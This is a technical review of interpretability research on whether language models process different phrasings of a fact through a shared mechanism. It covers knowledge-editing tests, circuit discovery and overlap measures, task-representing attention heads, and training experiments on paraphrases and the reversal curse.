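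Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, tested whether edits carry over to synonyms. In one example, they edited GPT-2 XL to complete "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer" instead of "dentist", but the model still answered "dentist" when "tooth pain" or "odontalgia" replaced "toothache". They also tested synonyms for the answer on a larger set. For example, a model edited to change Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics should also call him a linguist. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2, 96 to 100% of the edits succeeded, but the scores for synonyms were much lower.

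Scores for reversed statements were also low. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". It also completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", but that isn't a failure, because the edit didn't stop Rome from being Italy's capital. Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that ROME's edits work in only one direction, and that changing both directions takes two edits. If a model stores the two directions separately, no single state accounts for every way of stating the fact, but one state could still account for all the ways of asking about Canada's capital.

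### When only the last words matter

*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) describes a system in which paraphrases can succeed for reasons unrelated to meaning. Li's models have the same kind of n-gram memory as in the *EngramEdit* tests, and they look up entries by the last two or three tokens at each position. So we know exactly what two prompts must share to use the same entry.

Li stored four facts, each under one wording, and then tested each with that wording and four paraphrases. The model's top answer was right for 10 of the 20 prompts, but four of these were the original wordings, so the facts carried over to 6 of 16 paraphrases. The name of the user's doctor, stored under "My doctor's name is Dr.", also came up for "My physician's name is Dr." and "My GP is Dr.". Both prompts share the ending "is Dr." with the stored wording, which may explain their success better than an understanding of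 synonyms does. "Who is my doctor? Dr." lacks that ending and failed, even though it contains the word "doctor". If the shared ending is the cause, "My dentist's name is Dr." would also retrieve some of the same entries.

Li attributes the results to shared final words, and most of the results fit that explanation. After a company's headquarters was stored under "Stark Industries headquarters is in", the model gave it for "The Stark headquarters is in" but ranked it 1,950th among its answers for "Stark HQ is in". The exceptions are two questions about when Globex opens, which the model answered correctly although they share little more than the word "at" with the stored wording. A model might guess a typical opening hour without using the stored fact.

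When Li stored each fact under all five wordings, the model answered every prompt correctly. This version of the model is close to a real memorising network, with separate entries that happen to hold the same answer.

### Does an edit replace the old fact or override it?

An edit adds new information to the model. Even a perfect score would show only that this information carries over to every phrasing, not that the old information came from one place.

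Hase and colleagues found strong evidence of this gap. They took 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly, used causal tracing to find where each one had its strongest effects, and edited each fact with ROME at several layers. Edits did not work best where tracing located the fact, although they should have if editing worked by replacing a stored fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were very slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

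ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there wasn't much variation to explain. But the results were similar for success on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, and with other editing methods. Tracing explained the most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, as in tracing itself, and even then it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

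Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at other layers. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, a memorising network could pass the test. Suppose it has ten separate mechanisms for the ten Eiffel Tower prompts, each adding 5 points to the score for "Paris". An edit that adds 12 points to "Rome" whenever the name "Eiffel Tower" appears would change all ten answers to "Rome" and leave other landmarks alone. Generality and specificity would both be 100%, even though a separate mechanism produced each original answer.

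This is a realistic worry because the associations ROME added were far stronger than the ones they replaced. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the true answers in CounterFact a probability only 4.8 percentage points higher than the false ones on average. After editing, the false answers led by 97.9 points on the edited sentences and 62.7 on the paraphrases.

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing is still useful despite their results. It can show where activations carry information about a fact, and it helped to identify the end of the subject's name as the best position for an edit. But the results undermine the inference that if editing a layer works, the model stored the fact there. They matter less to a developer who only wants to correct an answer, because overriding the stored fact is as good as replacing it if the override works for every phrasing.

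We would learn more about the original mechanism by weakening it than by adding a rival. Some researchers have tried this with "knowledge neurons", individual MLP units that seem to contribute most to a model's recall of a fact. Niu and colleagues applied the method to grammar in BERT. Using only the words "this", "that", "these" and "those", they found one neuron for singular and one for plural. Setting the plural neuron to zero also made plural words they hadn't used in the search less likely, including "several" and "both". It had the same effect on "scattered", which isn't strictly plural but often comes before plural nouns, so the neuron seems to track which words occur together more than a rule of grammar.

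These changes reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between singular and plural. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite success rates from 1.66% to 47.86% for edits to knowledge neurons, depending on the model and dataset. Neurons found this way may contribute to many answers, but the model can usually produce the same answer without them.

### Do edits reach a fact's consequences?

In some results from 2022, edits seem to have changed more than a single word. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model wrote that Curie had collaborated with "a fellow physician" and invented the first vaccine. The model still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy and astrophysics, an error it had made before the edit. But the edit could have produced the same text about Curie just by making medical words more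 likely whenever his name appears, so this is weak evidence that the model inferred anything from the new fact.

Questions that combine the edited fact with another fact are a better test. If an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should answer "Boston" instead of "Dublin" when asked which city he went to university in. Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Yao and colleagues in which editing methods succeeded on about 90% of paraphrases but only about 50% of questions like this.

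*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* tests several kinds of consequence of an edit separately. After an edit about Prince's siblings, the model is asked for the profession of Prince's sibling, so it has to connect the new answer to another fact. It is also asked for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, so it has to identify the founder as Prince before it can use the edit. The second question is more relevant to phrasing because it refers to Prince without naming him. The benchmark also checks that adding a sibling doesn't remove the ones Prince already had.

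Phrasings may still share a common factor when a model fails on the first kind of question. The edit may supply "Harvard" for every wording, while a later step fails to look up Harvard's city. Models also sometimes fail to combine unedited facts, so a fair test would compare edited facts with unedited ones.

Li's system shows why most combinations fail. The model recalled 99.2% of single stored facts. It answered 91% of two-step questions whose final words matched the wording of the second fact, but only 13% of those that required it to combine the two facts. When the wording matched, the model was mostly looking up another stored fact rather than reasoning.

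### Edits in newer models

Editing a fact still works in newer models, and in tests from 2023 and 2024 most edits carried over to paraphrases. But researchers have since found that an edit can work for the sentence used to make it without changing what the model treats as true.

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine editing methods, including MEMIT and several later refinements, on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On CounterFact, the edited Llama model produced the new answer 96 to 98% of the time. They then added the word "not" to the prompts. For example, after an edit that gave the French actress Danielle Darrieux English as a mother tongue, the model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The new answer still followed the negated prompts 67 to 77% of the time. When they made the edits with the negated sentence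 instead, the denied answer still followed the positive prompt 76 to 86% of the time.

The researchers also asked the edited Qwen model whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. For CounterFact, it answered correctly only 27 to 37% of the time, although it completed the original sentences with the new answer 65 to 94% of the time. Both tests used the same names, so different names can't explain the gap.

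The edits affected the model's responses to negated prompts, which they should have left alone, and often failed to affect its answers to true-or-false questions, which depend on the same fact. Both results are consistent with an edit that makes the word "English" more likely after "Danielle Darrieux" without changing whatever the model uses to judge whether the statement is true.

Liu and colleagues conclude that success in model editing is largely an illusion and that all nine methods collapse under negation on all four datasets. Their figures don't quite support this. On WikiCounterfact, one of the four, edits to the Llama model succeeded 65 to 78% of the time, and the new answer followed the negated prompt only 4 to 8% of the time. Some of the failures may also have little to do with editing. Plenty of ordinary text says that someone's first language is not English, so "English" is a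 natural continuation whether or not the model has been edited. If the unedited model often answered "French" after "is not", then the model would handle negation no worse for edited facts than for facts it already knew.

The comparison with the 2022 results is also uneven because Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to each model, in batches of 100, whereas Meng and colleagues made one at a time. Thousands of accumulated edits could do damage that a single edit wouldn't. Both models are also much smaller than DeepSeek-V3, and larger models may behave differently.

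More recent studies that edit models with whole passages instead of single sentences have found a similar gap between performance on the text used for the edit and performance on questions about it. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) includes two examples from Llama 3.1. After an edit that should have placed Pidgeon Island in Asia, the model answered a direct question by saying it was in Oceania. After another, it gave the age at which Henry Feilden joined the local council as 35 instead of 25. These cases were chosen to show what the paper's own method can fix, so they aren't evidence of how common such failures are.

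## Do different phrasings run through the same circuit?

An edit can override a model's original mechanism, so researchers need another method to find out how the model produced its original answers. One option is to look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that reproduces its behaviour on a set of prompts with everything else disabled. Researchers can find a circuit for each phrasing and compare them, or test whether the circuit for one phrasing also works for another. Some have concluded from such tests that different phrasings use different circuits, and others that they all use the same components. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they counted as a rewording and which parts of the model they compared.

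### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers first describe the model as a graph. Each attention head and each MLP layer is a node, and an edge runs from a node to any later node that takes its output as input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters that is still popular in this research, has 32,491 edges. Llama-3.1-8B has roughly a million.

They then write pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. In a popular test, the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, so nothing in it favours Mary over John. The most direct way to score an edge is to run the model on the clean prompt, replace the signal on that edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, and measure how far the preference for "Mary" falls. But this takes a separate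 run for every edge.

Edge attribution patching estimates all the scores at once. It uses the gradient, which measures how fast the preference for the right answer, m, changes as the signal on an edge changes:

score = (clean signal − corrupted signal) × gradient of m

If the signal is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and m rises by 0.4 per unit of signal, the edge scores 0.8. (Real signals are vectors, so the multiplication is a dot product.) This estimate assumes the gradient stays the same between the two values, which is often false. A common refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps from the corrupted input to the clean one. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, also weight each step by how far the signal moves during it. In their tests, the resulting circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's when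 they drew a new sample of prompts.

Researchers usually average the scores over hundreds of prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges, often the top 5%.

The two prompts in a pair differ only in one detail, such as a name or a number. An edge that carries only information about the shared wording therefore has nearly the same signal in both runs and scores near zero. So these circuits mostly show how the model uses the changed detail, and leave out much of how it recognises what the prompt is asking for.

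### Scoring and comparing circuits

Faithfulness measures how much of the model's behaviour a circuit reproduces. To test a circuit, researchers give the model the clean prompt but hold every edge outside the circuit at its corrupted value. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use the standard formula:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) ÷ (m(G) − m(empty))

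Here m(G) is the result for the full model, m(C) is the result for the circuit, and m(empty) is the result when every edge has its corrupted value. Suppose m is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", and it is 5 for the full model, 3.8 for the circuit and −1 for the empty circuit. The faithfulness is then 4.8 ÷ 6, or 0.8.

Faithfulness can also go above 1 or below 0. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, give an example from a multiple-choice question about marketing. The full model scored −0.04, the corrupted prompt −0.16 and the circuit 0.10, for a faithfulness of about 2.2. The circuit scored higher than the full model, and the small difference between the scores for the clean and corrupted prompts magnified the discrepancy. Wu and Barez propose a stricter measure that treats overshooting as an error and gives this circuit a score of 0.

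To compare two circuits, researchers often use Jaccard overlap:

overlap = edges in both circuits ÷ edges in at least one of them

Suppose a model has 1,000 edges and two circuits contain 50 each. If they have 30 edges in common, their overlap (shared edges divided by total distinct edges) is 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43, even though each circuit shares 60% of its edges with the other. Two random sets of 50 edges would have 2.5 in common on average, so the chance baseline for circuits of this size is an overlap of about 0.026.

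Noise in the search also limits how much two circuits can overlap in practice. When Rai and colleagues split the prompts for one wording into two halves and found a circuit for each half, the two circuits overlapped by only 0.58. An overlap of 0.55 between two phrasings is therefore close to what one would expect if the model handled them identically. This limit is only approximate, since some circuits from different sets of prompts overlapped by more than 0.8, perhaps because half a set gives noisier results than a full one.

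### Evidence for separate circuits

Wu and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb. They took 1,000 sentence openings that followed various templates, found a circuit for each one and compared every pair of circuits. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. The search found similar circuits for similar sentences, so noise can't explain the separation.

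Wu and colleagues conclude that different templates activate different circuits. Since a task can have any number of templates, they think it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, or to predict reliably how an intervention will affect untested templates.

The templates aren't paraphrases of each other, however. After an opening such as "The book from the tables", the model has to ignore the nearest noun and make the verb agree with the first one, while after "The teachers said the parent" the verb has to agree with the nearest noun. These tasks might well require different mechanisms. The result is evidence against a single mechanism for subject-verb agreement, but it doesn't show that two wordings of one fact use separate mechanisms.

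One of their examples shows the risk for anyone who wants to control a model. The circuits for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent" had an overlap of only 0.126. On the teachers prompt, the full model gave the correct verb form a probability 0.120 higher than the wrong form, and the prompt's own circuit gave a difference of 0.072. With the circuit from the senators prompt, the difference was −0.224, meaning the wrong form was more probable. The teachers circuit worked fairly well on the senators prompt, with a difference of 0.257 compared with the full model's 0.353.

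Rai and colleagues tested borrowing on a larger scale, with GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their tasks were the one about Mary and John, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and tracking the contents of boxes ("The rose is in box C"). They made 32 versions of these tasks by changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter. For pairs of versions of the same task, they tested whether one version's circuit worked on the other. They counted a borrowed circuit as failing if it was less faithful than the other version's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

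Of the 136 pairs Rai and colleagues tested across the three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. They take this as evidence that a single task can involve several mechanisms.

Only about nine of these pairs clearly preserve the meaning, and none of the seven pairs that failed in both directions is among them. The nine change the wording of an addition question, the order in which the names first appear, or the punctuation of the box prompts. In 98 other pairs, the prompts differ in how many boxes they mention or in which box they ask about. Even the change from active to passive alters the meaning, since Mary receives the drink in "John gave a drink to" and gives it in "John was given a drink by".

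The table gives some of their results. A borrowed circuit is one the researchers found using the other version's prompts. The figures in the last two columns are in the same order.

| Versions compared | Edge overlap | Faithfulness of borrowed circuits | Faithfulness of own circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three wordings of an addition question (Llama) | 0.51–0.56 | 0.96–1.03 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Addition in words and in symbols (Llama) | 0.35 | 1.00, 0.90 | 0.97, 0.93 |
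| Distracting sentence and third person in the Mary and John task (Llama) | 0.47 | 0.91, 0.73 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| First name replaced by letters, and the reverse (GPT-2 small) | 0.30 | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.83, 0.73 |
| Last of eight boxes and first of eight boxes (Llama) | 0.45 | 0.52, 0.79 | 0.91, 0.97 |

The three addition questions use the phrases "the addition of 20 and 40", "the sum of 20 and 40" and "how much is 20 plus 40". They are the clearest paraphrases in the study, and their circuits were almost interchangeable. The table shows that overlap does not reliably predict whether a circuit will transfer. The circuits for addition in words and in symbols had an overlap of only 0.35, but each worked well on the other's task. The circuits in the next row overlapped more, but neither worked on the other's task.

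The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two may partly overlap. But some circuits may just be worse than others. Llama's circuit for prompts that mention Mary before John had a faithfulness of 0.85 both on those prompts and on prompts that mention John first. The transfer still counted as a failure because the circuit for John-first prompts scored 0.99.

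Other differences are clearly real. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored only 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the circuit for last-box questions scored 0.93. The overlap between circuits fell steadily as the boxes got farther apart, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring boxes to 0.41 for the first and last.

The addition results suggest that the three wordings have a causal common factor, since the edges found with one wording are enough to produce the answers for the others. But the same circuit handles every sum in the test, so it is a common factor for addition questions in general and not for the fact that 20 plus 40 is 60. The clean and corrupted prompts also differed only in their numbers, so the test might not detect it if the model recognised the three requests in different ways before using shared machinery to add the numbers.

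### One circuit can contain two mechanisms

Finding a single faithful circuit for a dataset that combines all the phrasings of a fact doesn't show that the phrasings share a mechanism. Rai and colleagues demonstrate this with addition and the box task, which they first confirmed use different circuits in Llama. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. They then searched for one circuit using an equal mixture of prompts from both tasks. It scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the dedicated circuit, and 0.70 on the box task, where the dedicated circuit scored 0.60.

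The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of the two dedicated circuits. About 28% of its edges appeared in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. Mixing doesn't always give this result. With plain edge attribution patching instead of EAP-IG, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on the box task.

A memorising network could pass the shortcut test in the same way, because a circuit containing all of the network's separate mechanisms would be perfectly faithful. Researchers therefore need to find a circuit for each phrasing separately and then swap the circuits.

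Rai and colleagues also tried automatically grouping prompts by which edges mattered for each one, before looking for circuits. This perfectly separated prompts from different tasks. It also largely separated the two versions in the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in both directions. However, only four of those pairs then had circuits that clearly worked for one version and not the other, compared with two under random grouping. For the remaining pairs, grouping by edges was not consistently better than random grouping, so the method can't yet detect subtler differences between phrasings.

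In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) look for circuits that stay the same when prompts are reworded. For each item in a task, they calculate how sensitive the model's performance is to each weight, then average the results over several paraphrases. They argue that averaging keeps what the paraphrases have in common and cancels out the effects of wording. They use these averages to rank the attention heads and MLP weights by importance. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, their rankings were about as good as those from attribution methods or better, and they didn't need corrupted prompts.

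Averaging sensitivity across wordings may be a good way to find important components, but it assumes the shared structure we want to test for. Suppose one head has a sensitivity of 10 for one wording and 0 for another, a second head has 0 and 10, and a third has 5 for both. All three average 5, so researchers can't tell them apart by the average, even though only the third serves both wordings equally.

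### Circuits that survive rewording

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied models that grade text, for example by rating how similar two sentences are. They used a form of attribution patching that also tracks positions in the prompt to find the circuits involved. When they paraphrased the instructions, the new circuits overlapped the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data did, which is a suitable ceiling. Only renaming the labels that mark the parts of the prompt noticeably reduced the overlap.

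This is good evidence for a causal common factor across different wordings of a grading instruction. As with addition, though, that factor serves a general skill. Because the clean and corrupted prompts differed in the material to be graded, the circuits may also omit some of the components that interpret the instruction.

Feldhus and colleagues also changed the format of the answer, which is a larger change than rewording. Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers found a circuit for each format and separated the edges in both circuits from those in only one. For a task about whether sentences are grammatical, 3 of the 17 heads they analysed in this model were in both circuits, 9 were only in the rating circuit and 5 were only in the yes-or-no circuit. They conclude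 that the model forms a judgment in a shared part of the circuit and that separate parts later turn it into an answer. If so, a model can give conflicting answers based on the same internal judgment.

The shared part is an imperfect common factor for judgment because it isn't used only for grading. Disabling it in Qwen2.5-7B reduced the model's accuracy on clinical knowledge questions from 78 to 48%. Disabling an equally large random set of components reduced it to about 20%, so the shared part mattered less for this knowledge than other components did. In Gemma-3-12B, disabling the shared part reduced accuracy from 79 to 18%, while disabling random components reduced it to 56%.

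Wu and Barez found a smaller common core in GPT-2 small. They found circuits of 500 edges from one prompt in the Mary and John task and from its "paraphrases", as well as one circuit for the task as a whole. All of these circuits shared 66 edges. Even three random sets of 500 edges would share only about 0.1 edges on average, so this core can't be a coincidence. But the "paraphrases" were nine other sentences from the same dataset, with different names and events, so the core is evidence of shared machinery for the task in one example. Wu and Barez describe it as preliminary.

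Their multiple-choice experiments are closer to our question because they used real paraphrases of individual questions. GPT-4o reworded each question nine times. Wu and Barez found a circuit for each of the ten wordings in Llama-3.2-1B, tested all ten on the original question and kept the best. With 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model's total, the best circuit scored about 0.6 on average by their stricter measure. Circuits found from the original question alone needed about 200,000 edges to score as well.

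A circuit found with one wording can work for another, sometimes better than the circuit found with the second wording. Wu and Barez attribute this to noise in the edge scores, since small errors can change which edges are included. Two circuits can therefore differ because of the search, even if the model handled both wordings identically.

Choosing the best of ten circuits also favours those that scored well by chance, so the result doesn't show how well a typical circuit transfers. Averaging the scores over all ten wordings did no better than using the original question alone, which is surprising if the wordings share one mechanism and differ only by noise. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging may give too little weight to edges that matter only for the original wording. If so, part of the mechanism would be specific to that wording.

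### Shared heads that are more or less active

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares attention heads instead of edges. Its prompts differ more than ordinary paraphrases do. Some describe a task, such as "The capital city of Japan is", and others only give examples of it, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:".

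Yang and colleagues interpreted each head by converting its output into the words it made most likely. Some heads, which they call lexical task heads, made words that described the task more likely. For both of the prompts about Japan, one head in Llama-3.1-8B did this with "cities" and similar words. The prompt with examples doesn't contain "city" or "capital", so the head can't simply have copied a word from that prompt. Other heads, called retrieval heads, made the answer itself more likely.

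On average across 17 tasks, 73% of the lexical task heads were shared between instruction prompts and example prompts. The criterion was generous, because a head qualified for a prompt style if its top ten words included a word for the task in at least 10% of prompts of that style. Similar tasks also shared many heads, so the overlap alone doesn't show that the heads did the same thing for both styles.

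They tested this with activation patching. They recorded the heads' average activations for one style of prompt and inserted them, at various strengths, while the model processed a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Activations from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts. As a control, they inserted activations from a related task, such as naming the country's currency, into the same heads, and these were much less effective. The heads therefore seem to carry similar information about the task for both styles, and different information for different tasks.

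This is stronger evidence for a causal common factor than the overlap is, because the researchers changed the state and the answers changed as predicted. The common factor represents what the prompt asks for, such as a capital city, across several wordings, but the model would need something else to represent the fact that Japan's capital is Tokyo. The factor is also only part of how the model represents the task. The interventions recovered between 10 and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Earlier research found another set of heads that represent tasks, and these heads mostly differ between instructions and examples.

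Yang and colleagues then studied why some prompts work better than others. When they asked Llama for the opposites of the same words, accuracy varied by up to a factor of four between prompts. The lexical task heads were generally more active when the model answered correctly. Prompts with more examples tended to produce more accurate answers, and in 14 of the 17 tasks, either the number of these heads or the strength of their output was also higher for those prompts.

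These are correlations, so the researchers also made the heads more active on prompts that the model had got wrong. This corrected some of the answers, and more of the retrieval heads favoured the right answer. This suggests that the heads can influence retrieval before the model answers, although the researchers sometimes made them more active than they normally are. In a similar test with code, intervening too strongly made the model repeat the word "Python".

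Ambiguous prompts can also activate the heads for another task. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Hwasong-6 is a missile, so "Hwasong-6: North Korea" fits both "product and producer" and "product and country". In prompts with this example, the heads for producers were less active than usual and the heads for countries were more active.

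Two phrasings can therefore depend on the same heads and still get different answers, because the heads are more active for one phrasing than for the other. This is compatible with causal systematicity, since Davies requires a common factor but doesn't require it to contribute equally to every answer.

### Edges, components and functions

Two circuits can have the same components but share no edges. Suppose heads A and B are in an early layer and heads C and D are in a later one. For one wording, A sends information to C and B sends information to D. For another, A sends it to D and B sends it to C. The overlap is 1 for components and 0 for edges. Feldhus and colleagues found a milder case in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B, where circuits for different grading tasks shared most of their components but fewer of their edges. The edges also varied between samples of the same data, so part of the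 difference probably came from the circuit search.

A component can also do different things for different prompts. The head that favoured "cities" in the prompts about Japan favoured "companies" when the model had to name the maker of a car. A count of shared components would include this head, even though replacing its output for one task with its output for the other would give the model the wrong information about what to retrieve.

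A circuit either includes an edge or leaves it out, so a difference in strength can look like a difference in structure. Suppose researchers keep the top 500 edges, and one edge ranks 450th for one phrasing and 550th for another. That edge will appear in only one circuit, even if it contributes almost equally to both answers. Overlap may also be low because the model has several circuits that can produce the same behaviour, and the search found a different one for each phrasing.

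So Davies's condition depends less on how much two whole circuits overlap than on whether some part of them contributes similarly to both answers. Researchers can test this by changing that part and checking the answers to both phrasings. If Feldhus and colleagues are right about grading, changing the shared judgment should affect both the rating and the yes-or-no answer, while changing a head that only the rating circuit uses should not affect the yes-or-no answer.

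## Do paraphrases in the training data produce a shared process?

Probes, edits and circuit comparisons usually start from a trained model. Researchers who control the training can choose which phrasings of a fact to include, then test the model on phrasings they left out. If a model was trained on only one wording of a fact and correctly answers a question that uses another, the answer must draw on something it learned from the first wording, unless it was correct by chance.

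### Biographies in one wording and in several

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people. They tested the models on questions about the other half, so the answers had to come from the biographies.

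With one biography per person, and its sentences always in the same order, the model could predict the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name. A larger model with 1,350 passes through the data did no better. With five biographies per person, in different wordings and sentence orders, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Changing the order seems to have mattered more than changing the wording, since five wordings in a fixed order gave 41% and one wording in five orders gave 70%.

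Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer scored about 2%, close to guessing, until the token just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the preceding sentences about the person's birth and education, which doesn't help when a question gives only the name. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, a probe could read all six facts almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them, because the model had already retrieved them from the name.

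A state that follows the name and encodes the employer is a good candidate for a causal common factor. But the researchers read this state without changing it. The answers must depend on weights that the biographies altered, but the model could have stored an employer five times, once for each biography, and used only one copy to answer the question.

When only some people had several versions of their biographies in the training data, the model also got better at answering questions about people who had just one. It had therefore learned something general about how to store or retrieve facts.

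*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the biographies from *Physics of Language Models* and treats varied text as crucial for knowledge that goes beyond memorisation. Paraphrasing is expensive, so Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, replace random tokens in the training text but still train the model to predict the original next token. They report that this consistently improves on ordinary training and reduces the need for paraphrases. Random replacements don't preserve meaning, so paraphrases may help partly by keeping a model from relying on the exact preceding words, not only by showing it that two sentences mean the same thing.

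### Facts learned in one direction

Training on many paraphrases of a fact may not help a model with a phrasing that reverses the fact's order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all with the description before the name. The model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name 0.1% of the time. For other facts, the model had read the name first, and giving it the description made the right name no more probable than a random one.

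The two questions have different answers, so a model could fail in this way and still use a single state for every way of asking who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. But the failure does show that a model can learn a sentence and many paraphrases of it without learning the fact in a form it can use in both directions.

Later work has found ways around the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) got much better results on reversed questions by also training models on text in reverse order, with names kept intact. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) found that ordinary transformers can learn to reverse facts if each person or relation is a single symbol instead of a name made of several tokens. They conjecture that models normally represent a person one way when reading the name and another way when about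 to produce it, so what they learn using one representation doesn't carry over to the other.

A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions may still store each direction separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models that learn by filling in hidden words. This training raised accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities to 86.4% for BERT-Large and 45.0% for Gemma-3 4B. Accuracy fell to zero if training never required the model to predict the celebrity's name, so the models needed practice at producing the name. The activations for a fact and its reverse were also far apart, and a linear classifier could not distinguish Gemma's pairs of a fact and its reverse from pairs of unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store a fact and its reverse as two entries.

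The activations are weaker evidence for this than the need for practice. The researchers recorded them just before the model answered, and the two directions have different answers, so the activations could be far apart even if both answers came from one stored fact. A more direct test would be to edit the fact in one direction and check the other, as Meng and colleagues did when they found that ROME's edits work in only one direction.

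### Learning a fact without learning to retrieve it

When a model fails on a new phrasing, it may have learned the fact too weakly or be unable to retrieve the fact from that phrasing. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated these explanations in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* by training models in two stages. Their main experiments trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on invented countries and capitals.

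In the first stage, one copy of the model read 1,000 facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another copy read the same facts in five forms, including the statement, a label ("Capital of A: B."), and an instruction ("Name the capital of A: B."). In the second stage, both copies read identical text containing 1,000 new facts, all written as plain statements and each repeated about eleven times. Any difference in how the two copies handled the new facts therefore came from the first stage.

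The table shows the share of 300 new facts for which each model named the right capital, averaged over eight training runs. Only the first prompt uses a form from the second stage.

| Prompt | Statement-only model | Five-form model |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 0.895 | 0.801 |
| "X's capital is" | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| "X capital:" | 0.000 | 0.227 |
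| "The capital of X:" | 0.024 | 0.993 |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.000 | 0.977 |

As far as Jang and colleagues could measure, both models had learned the new facts equally well, but the statement-only model always failed on the last prompt, the list form, while the other nearly always succeeded. Weak learning doesn't explain the failure, because the statement-only model still scored 0.000 after four times as much training on the statements. The same contrast appeared for currencies, populations, founders of organisations and birth years, and in Llama-3.2-1B, where the list-form scores were 0.048 and 0.997. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the statement-only model already scored 0.603, perhaps because its original training had included many similar lists.

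The list form is "Capital of X:" with a dash in front, and the five-form model had already been trained on 1,000 facts in the "Capital of X:" form during the first stage. "X's capital is" and "X capital:", which don't share any two consecutive tokens with the first-stage forms, improved much less, and one paraphrase got worse. The first stage therefore taught the model to handle prompts close to its training prompts, but not every way of asking for a capital.

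The practice still worked when its facts were false or weren't about capitals. When the first stage paired every country with another country's capital, accuracy on the list form was still 0.639. When it used currencies instead of capitals, accuracy was 0.900. The model could apply what it had learned about the form of a request to facts it read later.

Plain paraphrases did much less for the list form. In another experiment, Jang and colleagues trained a model only on statements in the first stage, then wrote 5% of the new facts in the five forms and the rest as statements. Accuracy on facts that appeared only as statements rose from 0.000 to 0.381. When the 5% appeared in declarative paraphrases instead, such as "X's capital is Y", accuracy reached only 0.003. But the researchers tested only prompts ending in a colon, whereas paraphrases like this one put "is" before the answer. The result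 therefore shows only that paraphrases of one type may not help with prompts of another type.

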